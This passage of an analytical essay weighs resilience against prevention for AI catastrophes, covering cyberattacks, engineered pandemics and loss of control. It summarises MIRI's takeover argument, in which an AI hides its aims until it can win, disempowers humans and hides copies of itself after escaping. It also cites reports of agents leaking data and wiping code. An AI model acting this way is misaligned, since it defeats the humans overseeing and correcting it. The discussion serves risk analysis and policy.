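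Wildavsky also thought that organizations can hardly become resilient without experiencing adversity. He described a "rule of sacrifice" in which parts of a system take risks, and sometimes fail, so that the whole can adapt. When one bank fails, for example, the others learn from it. This requires the parts to fail independently, and Short warns that in tightly connected technology they may not. Short also objects that Wildavsky says little about who suffers from the errors that everyone else learns from, and he calls the book's preference for resilience questionable and perhaps dangerous.

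Other readers differ on when resilience should come first. Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, thought anticipation suited familiar technologies without catastrophic consequences, and that a general capacity to respond might be better for unfamiliar ones. Baum (2015), in *Risk and Resilience for Unknown, Unquantifiable, Systemic, and Unlikely/Catastrophic Threats*, by contrast, used AI as an example of a poorly understood threat for which lowering the probability may work better than building resilience. The two views are compatible if some unfamiliar dangers are survivable and others are not. Wildavsky's argument is a good one for the survivable ones.

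### Fire and electricity

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, left its frontier research in March 2026 to run the AI resilience program at the OpenAI Foundation. In the June essay introducing the program, Zaremba argues from the history of fire and electricity. Fire burned cities down until people adopted fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. Electricity came to Manhattan in 1882 with Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station. Over the following years it electrocuted workers and bystanders across the country, and some cities debated giving it up. Then insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national code made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

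Zaremba expects AI to need the same layers of protection. He writes that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, which he now considers critical but only part of the answer. He was blunter in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, an interview with Heath (2026), where he said "There is no way to align fire." He said the same was true of electricity, so "we need to be resilient to the outcomes". Heath took this to mean that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable.

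The history is sound, but much of it is about prevention. Hydrants and fire departments deal with fires that have already started, while insulation keeps a wire from starting one and a circuit breaker cuts the current before the wire overheats. Building codes prohibit unsafe construction years before any fire, and a laboratory that tests appliances is more like a regulator that tests AI models than like a firefighter. In a sense, engineers did align electricity, by designing equipment that keeps the current where people want it.

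Zaremba's program reflects this better than his remark does. Its branch for AI model safety covers alignment research and independent institutions to evaluate models, and its work on biology includes keeping expertise and materials away from attackers. All of this is prevention under another name. According to Heath, Zaremba also uses a memoir of the campaign that eradicated smallpox as a guide, and eradicating a disease is a very complete form of prevention.

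A bigger weakness in the comparison is that cities survived their fires and could learn from them. A great fire destroyed part of one city, and people there and elsewhere could then change how they built. Zaremba admits that AI allows less time, since resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but he does not discuss whether the early AI disasters would be small enough to learn from. He also warns that AI models could deceive people or pursue aims their designers never intended. Fire and electricity have no goals, so the history of making them safer does not prepare anyone for that problem.

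### Resilience as a national advantage

A government might doubt all of this and still prioritize resilience out of self-interest. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries that handle AI accidents well could overtake those that develop advanced AI first.

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that when the parts of a complex system are tightly connected, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, so some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems. Jackson cites reports of agents leaking sensitive information and wiping companies' code, and a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These reports also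 weaken one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for calling catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that organizations will demonstrate that AI systems are reliable before trusting them with anything important.

If accidents are routine, a country gains from AI only what remains after it has paid for them. Jackson imagines a leader that gets advanced AI first and a runner-up that gets it later with accident costs 5 percent lower. If the leader has a head start of *L* years and a net gain of *a* per year, and the runner-up gains *b* per year, their totals are equal at the time *T* when *aT* = *b*(*T* − *L*), so

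*T* = *Lb*/(*b* − *a*)

Suppose that the head start is three years and that AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year before costs.

| Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | Runner-up catches up after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.5 | 543 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 63 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 10 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Already ahead |

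In the last row, the leader loses by using AI at all, so a country that hasn't started is better off. In the first row, 5 percent is worth almost nothing. Jackson's argument therefore depends on accidents cancelling most of the benefits. Jackson acknowledges this, saying that resilience is less critical in mild futures but could decide a nation's survival in severe ones. The example also assumes that costs never change and that the leader can't use its head start to hold the runner-up back. Jackson concentrates on futures that fall short of human extinction, where relative advantage still matters.

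Many of the measures Jackson recommends are cheap and unglamorous. Companies could cap how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour. Power and water operators could keep manual controls working, and data center operators could develop ways to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off the rest. Jackson compares these measures to firebreaks. Like Zaremba's circuit breakers, they often stop an accident as well as contain it.

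A country keeps much of the benefit of its own resilience, which gives its government a motive to prepare that the public-goods account leaves out. The motive is weaker for a single company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, scholars of infrastructure worried that firms would not pay for protection if a careless company on the same network could still bring them down. Jackson expects the same problem with AI, and suggests that companies could solve it together or governments could take the lead.

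## The view that prevention must come first

Jackson set human extinction aside, and Wildavsky made an exception for difficulties from which nobody could recover. People who put prevention first think advanced AI falls under Wildavsky's exception. Their best-known work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, on the book's website, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward".

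In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) write that "humanity can probably survive" AI disasters such as economic upheaval, wars, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and police states. Their case for prevention rests mainly on the risk that AI systems stop being tools and permanently take power from people.

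### Why nobody could recover

MIRI makes most of the argument in *The Problem*, a long statement of its position. It has four steps:

1. Recovery needs survivors who still have the power to rebuild.
2. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to remove them or their power.
3. It would be able to.
4. Humanity would not get a second try.

If all four hold, the only measures that help are those that keep such an AI from existing.

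The first step is close to true by definition, and it covers more than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the future and any way of regaining it. A shelter full of food might prevent extinction without preventing disempowerment.

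For the second step, MIRI argues that an AI pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running, has more resources and faces no rivals. An AI that doesn't hate humans could still have reason to act against them, because they could switch it off or build a competing superintelligence, and they depend on land, energy and air that it could use for something else.

For the third, MIRI imagines an AI equivalent to a nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week, though experiments would slow them down. Such an AI would stay hidden, or make itself indispensable, until it could win. It could prepare many ways of taking over at once and would need only one to work. Survivors in remote places might not last long, since heat and waste from fast-growing automated industry could make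 the Earth uninhabitable within months.

The fourth step concerns the way companies improve today's AI, by finding out what goes wrong and retraining it. MIRI thinks this method fails for a superintelligence, because a test in which an AI has no real chance of taking over can't show what it would do if it had one.

The argument depends most on steps two and three, which many experts doubt. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, thinks the case depends on unsettled questions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that humans are widely dispersed and adaptable, so an argument that AI would cause extinction has to explain separately why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't act aggressively. Scher and colleagues report that many experts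 put it at around 10 percent, and argue that even that is far more than any government accepts from, say, a nuclear plant. They are right that the case for prevention doesn't need the higher figure.

### What they want to stop

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require supervision of those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. People could keep using existing AI.

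The agreement would also ban some AI research. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so after five years the same capability would take less than a two-hundredth as much. Bernardi and colleagues, like Narayanan and Kapoor, see this trend as a reason not to rely on restrictions, but Scher and colleagues conclude that the research driving it should be restricted. Scher and colleagues also treat specialized chips as the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor say AI lacks. Chips are a plausible bottleneck for training new models, but a much weaker one for running models that people have already downloaded.

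A broader group supports a simpler demand, a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published this demand as a one-sentence statement on October 22, 2025. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the institute published a newsletter soon afterwards.

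The institute also commissioned a US poll, which Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64 percent of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the second figure when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Stuart Russell, another signatory, said the statement only demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense.

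The statement does not address resilience, and people can sign it and still want more resilience. Bengio also led the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats resilience as part of defense in depth. The conflict comes from three further claims, which people often treat as one.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Resilience is useless against the worst case | The AI can get past every defense, including physical ones, before people can respond |
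| Resilience takes effort from prevention | The same money, people or attention would otherwise have gone to prevention and done more good there |
| Resilience makes dangerous AI seem inevitable and survivable | People draw that conclusion from preparations, and it costs a halt support it needed to succeed |

### Whether resilience is useless against the worst case

Scher and colleagues call it a noble but insufficient aim for society to build defenses and adapt to AI, as it does with most dangerous technologies. They expect AI to produce some weapons that are cheap to use and practically impossible to defend against, possibly including biological ones. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have a head start. A superintelligence might also invent technology that nobody had prepared for. The risk grows with the number of new weapons. If AI research led to 20, and each independently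 had a 10 percent chance of being impossible to defend against, there would be an 88 percent chance of at least one such weapon.

Preparation can still be useful when it isn't sufficient, though. A country that can't stop an engineered pathogen may still be able to halve the deaths. Preparation could help enormously in all the catastrophes that Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive.

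Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, disputes the claim even for a hostile superintelligence. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), he separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that people have neglected planning for such incidents because they assumed nobody could manage one, citing Yudkowsky and Soares as an example. He thinks resilience could turn some of the impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

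People would do this by relying on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can get around, so they wouldn't have to outsmart the AI. Robots could be designed to stop working unless hardware under human control regularly sent them a cryptographic authorization. Power stations could keep a manual shutdown that no cyberattack can bypass, and restarting them could require two people on site. An escaped AI would then have to use riskier methods, such as persuading people to help it.

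Gruetzemacher's approach is a good answer to the idea that intelligence beats everything, but it has gaps. It needs an exhaustive list of the conditions that keep control recoverable, and he doesn't know which organization could produce one. MIRI would reply that people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of them. Gruetzemacher also concedes that many resilience measures may do little unless countries adopt them worldwide. That makes them harder to achieve than his description of resilience as "politically tractable" suggests, because they would need international cooperation closer to what a halt requires.

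Writers also disagree about whether people would have time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Will there be warning shots?* that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." On this view, any disaster that people survive and learn from will come from a much weaker AI. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that early writers expected a sudden jump from apparent safety to defeat, and that this looks less likely now that AI's abilities have developed so unevenly. An AI might be good enough at deception to attempt an escape but too poor at planning to succeed. This reply would be weaker if AI research accelerated rapidly, because a successful attempt could follow very soon after a failed one.

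So the claim holds only if the AI becomes as capable as MIRI expects, and does so quickly. If the AI is weaker, or humans lose control more slowly, preparations could decide the outcome.

### Whether it takes effort from prevention

Scher and colleagues argue that defensive technology won't be enough, but they don't object to its cost. Even so, the worry that it competes with prevention makes sense on their assumptions, because so much depends on small changes in the worst risk.

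In the earlier pandemic example, masks and vaccines that halved the deaths would save 500,000 lives in expectation. More than 8 billion people are alive, so raising the chance of extinction by one in 16,000 would cause as many expected deaths as the masks and vaccines prevented. Someone who takes extinction seriously can therefore support pandemic defenses in principle and still object if they distract governments even slightly from prevention.

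By the same arithmetic, the value of the defenses would double if they instead lowered the chance of extinction by one in 16,000, perhaps because a government that had prepared was more ready to shut down a dangerous AI. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the calculation can't settle which side is right. But it shows that the indirect effects of resilience on prevention could matter more than the lives it saves directly.

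Resilience work has so far shown little sign of crowding out prevention within AI safety. Gruetzemacher says the field has concentrated almost entirely on prevention and alignment, and *Preparing for a warning shot* says that almost no one is working on how to respond to early disasters. The two also need different skills, so an expert on emergency food supplies would probably not otherwise be inspecting chips or working on alignment. Resilience could more easily compete with prevention for politicians' attention, because a halt to AI development would need a lot of it from heads of government.

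Some work serves both prevention and resilience. MIRI's most urgent request is for an "off switch", meaning the chip tracking, legal powers and chain of command that governments would need to shut down advanced AI projects. MIRI notes this would also help with smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic, or AI systems stuck in a loop that slows down the internet. It hopes these uses will win the off switch wider support than a ban would get.

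### Whether it makes dangerous AI seem inevitable

The third claim is the most serious for anyone who wants both prevention and resilience, because it means preparation could do harm even if it required no resources. A halt works only if governments believe others will join it. If they all assume dangerous AI is coming anyway, none has much reason to try to stop it, and the assumption becomes self-fulfilling. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, has discussed on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether this kind of resignation is part of the danger.

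Some supporters of defensive technology do think, as critics fear, that defenses could justify going ahead with AI. The blog post *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* expresses the hope that defenses will lower the risks enough "to make it worthwhile to proceed with AI". Zaremba's remark that nobody can align fire could leave a similar impression. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine AI companies responding to a terrorist's AI-designed plague by asking permission to rush ahead with a better AI for fighting pandemics.

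Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from COVID-19. They think the mere possibility that the virus escaped from a laboratory, which scientists never settled, should have led governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They write that as of August 2025, such research continued around the world with few restrictions. This is decent evidence that disasters don't automatically lead to prevention, but not that preparedness hinders it, since most countries were badly prepared for COVID-19 and still didn't ban the experiments.

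People can prepare for a disaster without believing it is inevitable, as they do when they buy fire extinguishers. Whether protection makes people less careful is an empirical question, and MIRI's writing includes little evidence on it.

The claim also assumes that a halt is possible, which critics doubt. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree. A pause by the United States alone might gain only six months before a Chinese company caught up. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with less demanding steps such as transparency between governments. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that countries already ban or heavily regulate many technologies. This shows that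 a technology can be stopped, but not that governments would stop one this profitable in time. If they don't, the case for resilience gets stronger.

### A critique from outside AI safety

Other critics share the complaint about inevitability but not MIRI's fears. In *Preparedness*, the critical theorist Fabio Vighi (2026) discusses the cyberattack that hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on November 26, 2026, and hurt the old and the poor most. After the attack, Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, warned of something potentially as dramatic as COVID-19 and called for national resilience. Vighi argues that such warnings teach people to accept the shock before it arrives. Governments then judge themselves by how quickly they manage the symptoms, and nobody asks about the causes, which he says include an AI boom that runs on debt, inflated share prices and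 companies financing one another. In his view, fear of an attack brings business to cybersecurity firms and helps keep the boom going, so preparedness protects the economic order that created the risk.

Palladium's *Frontier Panic* describes a similar change in environmental politics, where a focus on resilience to climate chaos replaced an older concern with clean air and water. *Beyond defensive technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint from within AI safety, arguing that defensive technologies tend to preserve the status quo.

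Vighi is persuasive about who profits, but preparedness can still be needed even if some people profit from the threat. Preparedness would protect the system only if it reduced the demand for changing it, and Vighi's own example fits this poorly. By his account, Lawrence urged leaders to fix the vulnerabilities at their source and criticized both the government and the technology lobby. This kind of criticism also doesn't necessarily favor a halt. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the reverse accusation, that warnings about superintelligence distract people from the harm AI systems do now and serve those who want to control the technology.

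### What a halt would need

A government that stops AI may have to do without it, to a degree that depends on the timing. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would stop the training of more capable models and leave existing ones running, so an early halt would disrupt daily life relatively little. They warn that this changes once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to use. Governments would then also have to control the running of AI systems, by which time hospitals, banks and ports might depend on them.

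If an AI had already escaped, the measures would be harsher. Gruetzemacher's plans range from isolating a few computers to cutting off national networks and, in the worst case, electricity. Supply chains for food and medicine depend on both, so the shutdown could be a catastrophe too. He therefore wants governments to prepare for the damage a shutdown would do, starting with food, so that leaders are willing to order one. An escaped AI might also have hidden copies of itself on ordinary people's devices, to restart once the networks came back. A society that could manage without networks for only a few days might have to reconnect before anyone had found the copies.

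Advocates of a halt support some resilience measures. MIRI wants to keep critical infrastructure from becoming dependent on AI, and warns that the opportunity to do so may be closing. Yudkowsky and Soares want officials to have a response ready for the first serious AI disaster, because governments in a crisis tend to use plans they already have. Their example is the US invasion of Iraq, which some officials had wanted before the attacks of September 11. Nisan Stiennon, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, thinks survival probably depends on an international agreement to restrict AI. If that happens, Stiennon (2026) adds, "let us hope we are resilient!"

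MIRI mostly asks governments to prepare the ability to stop AI, rather than vaccines or food stores. But the later a halt comes, the more it will also depend on vaccines and food stores, and on whether hospitals can still treat patients with their AI systems switched off.

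## Which AI catastrophes a society could withstand

People who prioritize resilience often have different catastrophes in mind from those who prioritize prevention. A hospital that can work for a week without its computer network is ready for most cyberattacks, but only partly ready for a pandemic and hardly ready for an AI that has permanently taken over the power supply.

The catastrophes can be compared by what resilience would consist of, how much harm it could avert, how long it would take to build, and how well it has been tested. The harm averted matters most, because it determines how much extra risk a society can take on and still be better off.

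| | Cyberattacks | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What resilience consists of | Software patches, fewer systems exposed to the internet, staff who watch for intruders, manual fallbacks | DNA screening, early detection, clean air, respirators, vaccines | Physical control over power, networks and robots; food and medicine for a shutdown |
| Harm it could avert | Most of the harm from recent attacks, less certain against the newest models | Little or nearly all, depending on the pathogen and how many measures are ready | Unknown, possibly none against a far more capable AI |
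| Time to build | Hours for a patch, years for old equipment | Months for stockpiles, years for buildings and factories | Probably years, with international cooperation |
| How well tested | Constantly, by real attackers | Partly, by COVID-19 and trials of single measures | Only by small incidents and by similar measures in other industries |

### Cyberattacks

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers take software that security teams wrote to test their own defenses and run it on a cheap open model or on illegally resold access to a commercial one. The resulting AI agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, at little cost. In minutes, they can find a forgotten password or key that might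 once have gone unnoticed for years.

However, the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the NCSC concluded that standard good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so for now they are easy to detect. This is unusually good evidence for resilience because it comes from real attacks.

It is less reassuring about what organizations will do. The NCSC can count only the attacks it detects, so the evidence may leave out intruders who went unnoticed. Many organizations, including most Australian government bodies, don't follow good practice. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, had warned three weeks earlier about weaknesses that organizations had tolerated "for far too long".

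AI helps defenders too. Horne said in the same warning that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a patch only protects people who install it. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on. This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about cybersecurity.

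A week after the NCSC's November report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more worrying result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The AI models started without an account on the company's systems and had to gain administrator control of its research computers. Two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. In April, AISI had reported the first model to get through a small, weakly defended network.

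GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). At that price, an attacker could try a thousand networks for $168,000.

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network was smaller and simpler than most real ones. Its computers had automated protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to an intrusion, which matters a lot if AI attacks are as easy to detect as the NCSC found. The result shows that strong automated protection is no longer enough by itself, but a company that also responded to intrusions might have kept its research.

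KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Few hospitals can patch equipment that quickly when it must keep running. Good security practice may still stop nearly all attacks, but it is becoming harder to follow.

Other failures would need no attacker. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) set out a resilience agenda in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They worry that AI is becoming essential to the power grid, transport and communications while depending on power, water and communications to run. A power cut could therefore disable the AI that operators need to restore the power. And as AI replaces workers, fewer people can step in.

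Pendleton and colleagues cite the 1990s as a precedent. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet then and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper's recommendation is that governments and companies start now to apply proven methods for adopting risky technology, before changing course becomes too expensive. Pendleton and colleagues think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost. This is sensible, but a boom also gives companies a reason to connect systems quickly and leave resilience for later.

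Manual fallbacks would help in either case. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by a retired US special forces officer, cites the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline. The attack affected accounting and billing but disrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast, perhaps because the company had not planned properly for a manual shutdown and restart. The essay recommends the military habit of having a primary system and three backups. It also points out that American disaster relief relies on help from unaffected regions, which would be difficult to send if an AI-enabled attack hit many regions at once.

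### What Moonshot's filter prevented

Prevention can rarely be quantified, but Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, published some figures in October 2026. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It also trained a version with that material left in, and compared how often the two models could exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results.

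| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts raised the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent of tasks but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It is apparently hard to keep a model that writes software well from also being good at breaking it.

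Moonshot said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It succeeded among the models in the table, since the released version scored below DeepSeek's model and an unfiltered version would have scored above it. But an attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead, so the filter withheld at most the difference between DeepSeek's 85.7 percent and the unfiltered version's 90.5 percent. Each filter would have done more to limit attackers if every company had filtered its training data.

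The filter also had a downside for defenders. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but a model that is worse at exploiting flaws is probably worse at checking for them.

The figures for good practice and this filter measure different things, although good practice looks far more effective. The NCSC was describing attacks on organizations that could have followed its advice, while Moonshot counted tasks in a test. Suppose that good practice stops 95 of every 100 attacks, and that a filter makes a tenth of attacks fail. Out of 100 attacks, an organization with good practice would suffer five successful ones without the filter and 4.5 with it, while an organization with no defenses would go from 100 to 90. Resilience and prevention are substitutes here, since the filter stops far fewer attacks on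 well-defended organizations, but the filter also protects organizations that neglect their defenses, such as a clinic that never installs patches.

### Adaptation buffers

A filter that attackers will eventually get around can still be useful if it gives defenders time. In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It lasts from when the best AI models gain a dangerous capability until almost anyone can get it.

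Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner starts from the fact that any given level of AI capability gets cheaper to reach over time, even as the best models get more expensive to train. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. She would therefore rather use the time before a capability spreads to prepare for it than try to ban it permanently.

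A society is ready if

*W* − *F* ≥ *P*

where *F* is the date when people can clearly see the capability coming, *W* is the date when it becomes widely available, and *P* is the time they need to prepare. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can keep new models private for a while, which delays *W*, and better tests and forecasts can bring *F* forward. Governments could also shorten *P*, for example by signing contracts for protective equipment before an emergency.

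In 2026 open-weight models leave little time between *F* and *W*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider for cyberattacks. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the top open model on an index of cyber skills, six to seven months behind the best closed models.

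GPT-6 Astra, the less efficient of the two models that broke into AISI's network, was already out in October 2026. If the lag between the leading models and those anyone can download stays the same, a downloadable model could do as well by about May 2027.

The real buffer might be longer than that, because Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, too many to run on a laptop, and AI companies can anticipate a capability before they release it. But it might also be shorter, because, as Toner warns, new techniques could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. An attacker who buys illegal access to a closed model also doesn't have to wait for an open one, if he can get past the closed model's safeguards.

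Many preparations take longer than six or seven months. The new US policy on DNA screening, for example, will take full effect only after eleven months. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous capability appears every four months and each takes a year to prepare for, a government will always be running three emergency programs. Toner is pessimistic about a world where several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She still prefers adaptation to indefinite restriction, though delaying releases would be especially valuable in that world.

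### Engineered pandemics

Pandemic defenses are slow to build, but many of them work against almost any airborne pathogen. A government can start on clean air and respirators without knowing which virus an AI model might help someone make.

How much harm they avert depends heavily on how many are in place. Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while *R* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. In a standard simple model, where nobody starts out immune and everyone mixes evenly, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies

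*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

The table shows what happens if a government adds measures that each halve transmission.

| Measures in place | Share infected if *R* starts at 3 | Share infected if *R* starts at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 99.7% |
| One | 58% | 94% |
| Two | Outbreak dies out | 58% |
| Three | Outbreak dies out | Outbreak dies out |

Against the more contagious pathogen, the first measure spares about 6 percent of the population, the second another 36 percent and the third another 58 percent. Pandemic defenses therefore make each other more effective until there are enough of them to stop the outbreak, and a trial of any one alone may make it look nearly useless. The same is true of a prevention measure that keeps the most contagious pathogens out of reach, because it could limit outbreaks to those that existing defenses can stop.

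It is less clear whether real measures can halve transmission. Masks are the best-tested example. Abaluck and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized trial with more than 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, reported in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*. Promoting masks raised proper use from 13 to 42 percent, and infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. That is useful for a cheap program but well short of half, though most of the masks were surgical or cloth and most people still weren't wearing them properly.

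Respirators, which seal against the face, protect much better. US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted half-face respirator cuts the contaminants its wearer inhales to a tenth. If an unprotected shift would infect half the nurses on a ward, the same shift with respirators would infect about 7 percent, assuming the standard exponential relationship between dose and infection risk. Over 30 such shifts, seven in eight nurses would still catch the disease. A stockpile of respirators can keep essential services going for a while, but longer protection also requires cleaner air or better equipment for workers.

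Cleaning the air has worked well in the laboratory. Eadie and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, tested lamps whose ultraviolet light kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. Ventilation was replacing the chamber's air three times an hour, and the lamps killed airborne bacteria as fast as another 184 air changes an hour would have removed them. Because the amount left in the air is inversely proportional to the total removal rate, the lamps cut it to 3/187, or 1.6 percent, of its previous level, while doubling the ventilation would only have halved it.

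But a chamber is a favorable setting. People also infect one another at close range and at home, where there may be no lamps. Installing lamps in schools, offices and buses would take years, so a government couldn't do it in a short buffer.

Early detection gives the other measures more time. If infections double every three days, a monitoring system that detects an outbreak two weeks sooner catches it at about a twenty-fifth of the size. Contact tracers might manage 200 cases but not 5,000. The benefit disappears if officials wait two weeks before acting.

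DNA screening is meant to prevent outbreaks, and its record is mixed. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers filled test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Verified screeners, which the new US policy requires, should do better. But an attacker can order from the least careful supplier they can find, so getting the last few suppliers to join matters more than their market share suggests.

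Vaccines could eventually end a pandemic, but Britain authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. That was extremely fast for a vaccine but far too late for the first wave. Those months would be much worse with an engineered pathogen that killed a larger share of the people it infected, because essential workers might refuse to leave home.

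All of this costs little compared with a pandemic. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparedness, more than a third of it on vaccines. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, including lost lives and health. The plan would have cost 0.4 percent of that. With a one-in-five chance of another pandemic on the same scale during those years, the plan would need to avert only 2 percent of the damage to pay for itself.

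The economic case for these measures is therefore very strong even if they work poorly. Relying on them is much harder to justify, because nobody has tried them all together against a pathogen designed to spread.

### Loss of control

Gruetzemacher distinguishes scenarios where regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. People need plans for responding to the first kind, but they can only keep the second kind from arising, because no response would work. What Gruetzemacher calls resilience to impossible scenarios is therefore close to prevention, except that it assumes an AI has already escaped.

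Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental loss of control, no AI is trying to take over. Thousands of AI agents might react to one another too fast for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. Or a society might hand over more and more work to AI for years until it could no longer manage without it, which he calls "slow capture". In an adversarial case, an AI deliberately works against human control.

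For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that cut connections quickly and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices plunge, and nuclear reactors shut down when something goes wrong. If a breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. Responding to an adversary requires deliberate measures that get stronger in steps and stay in place until people have checked that the danger is over.

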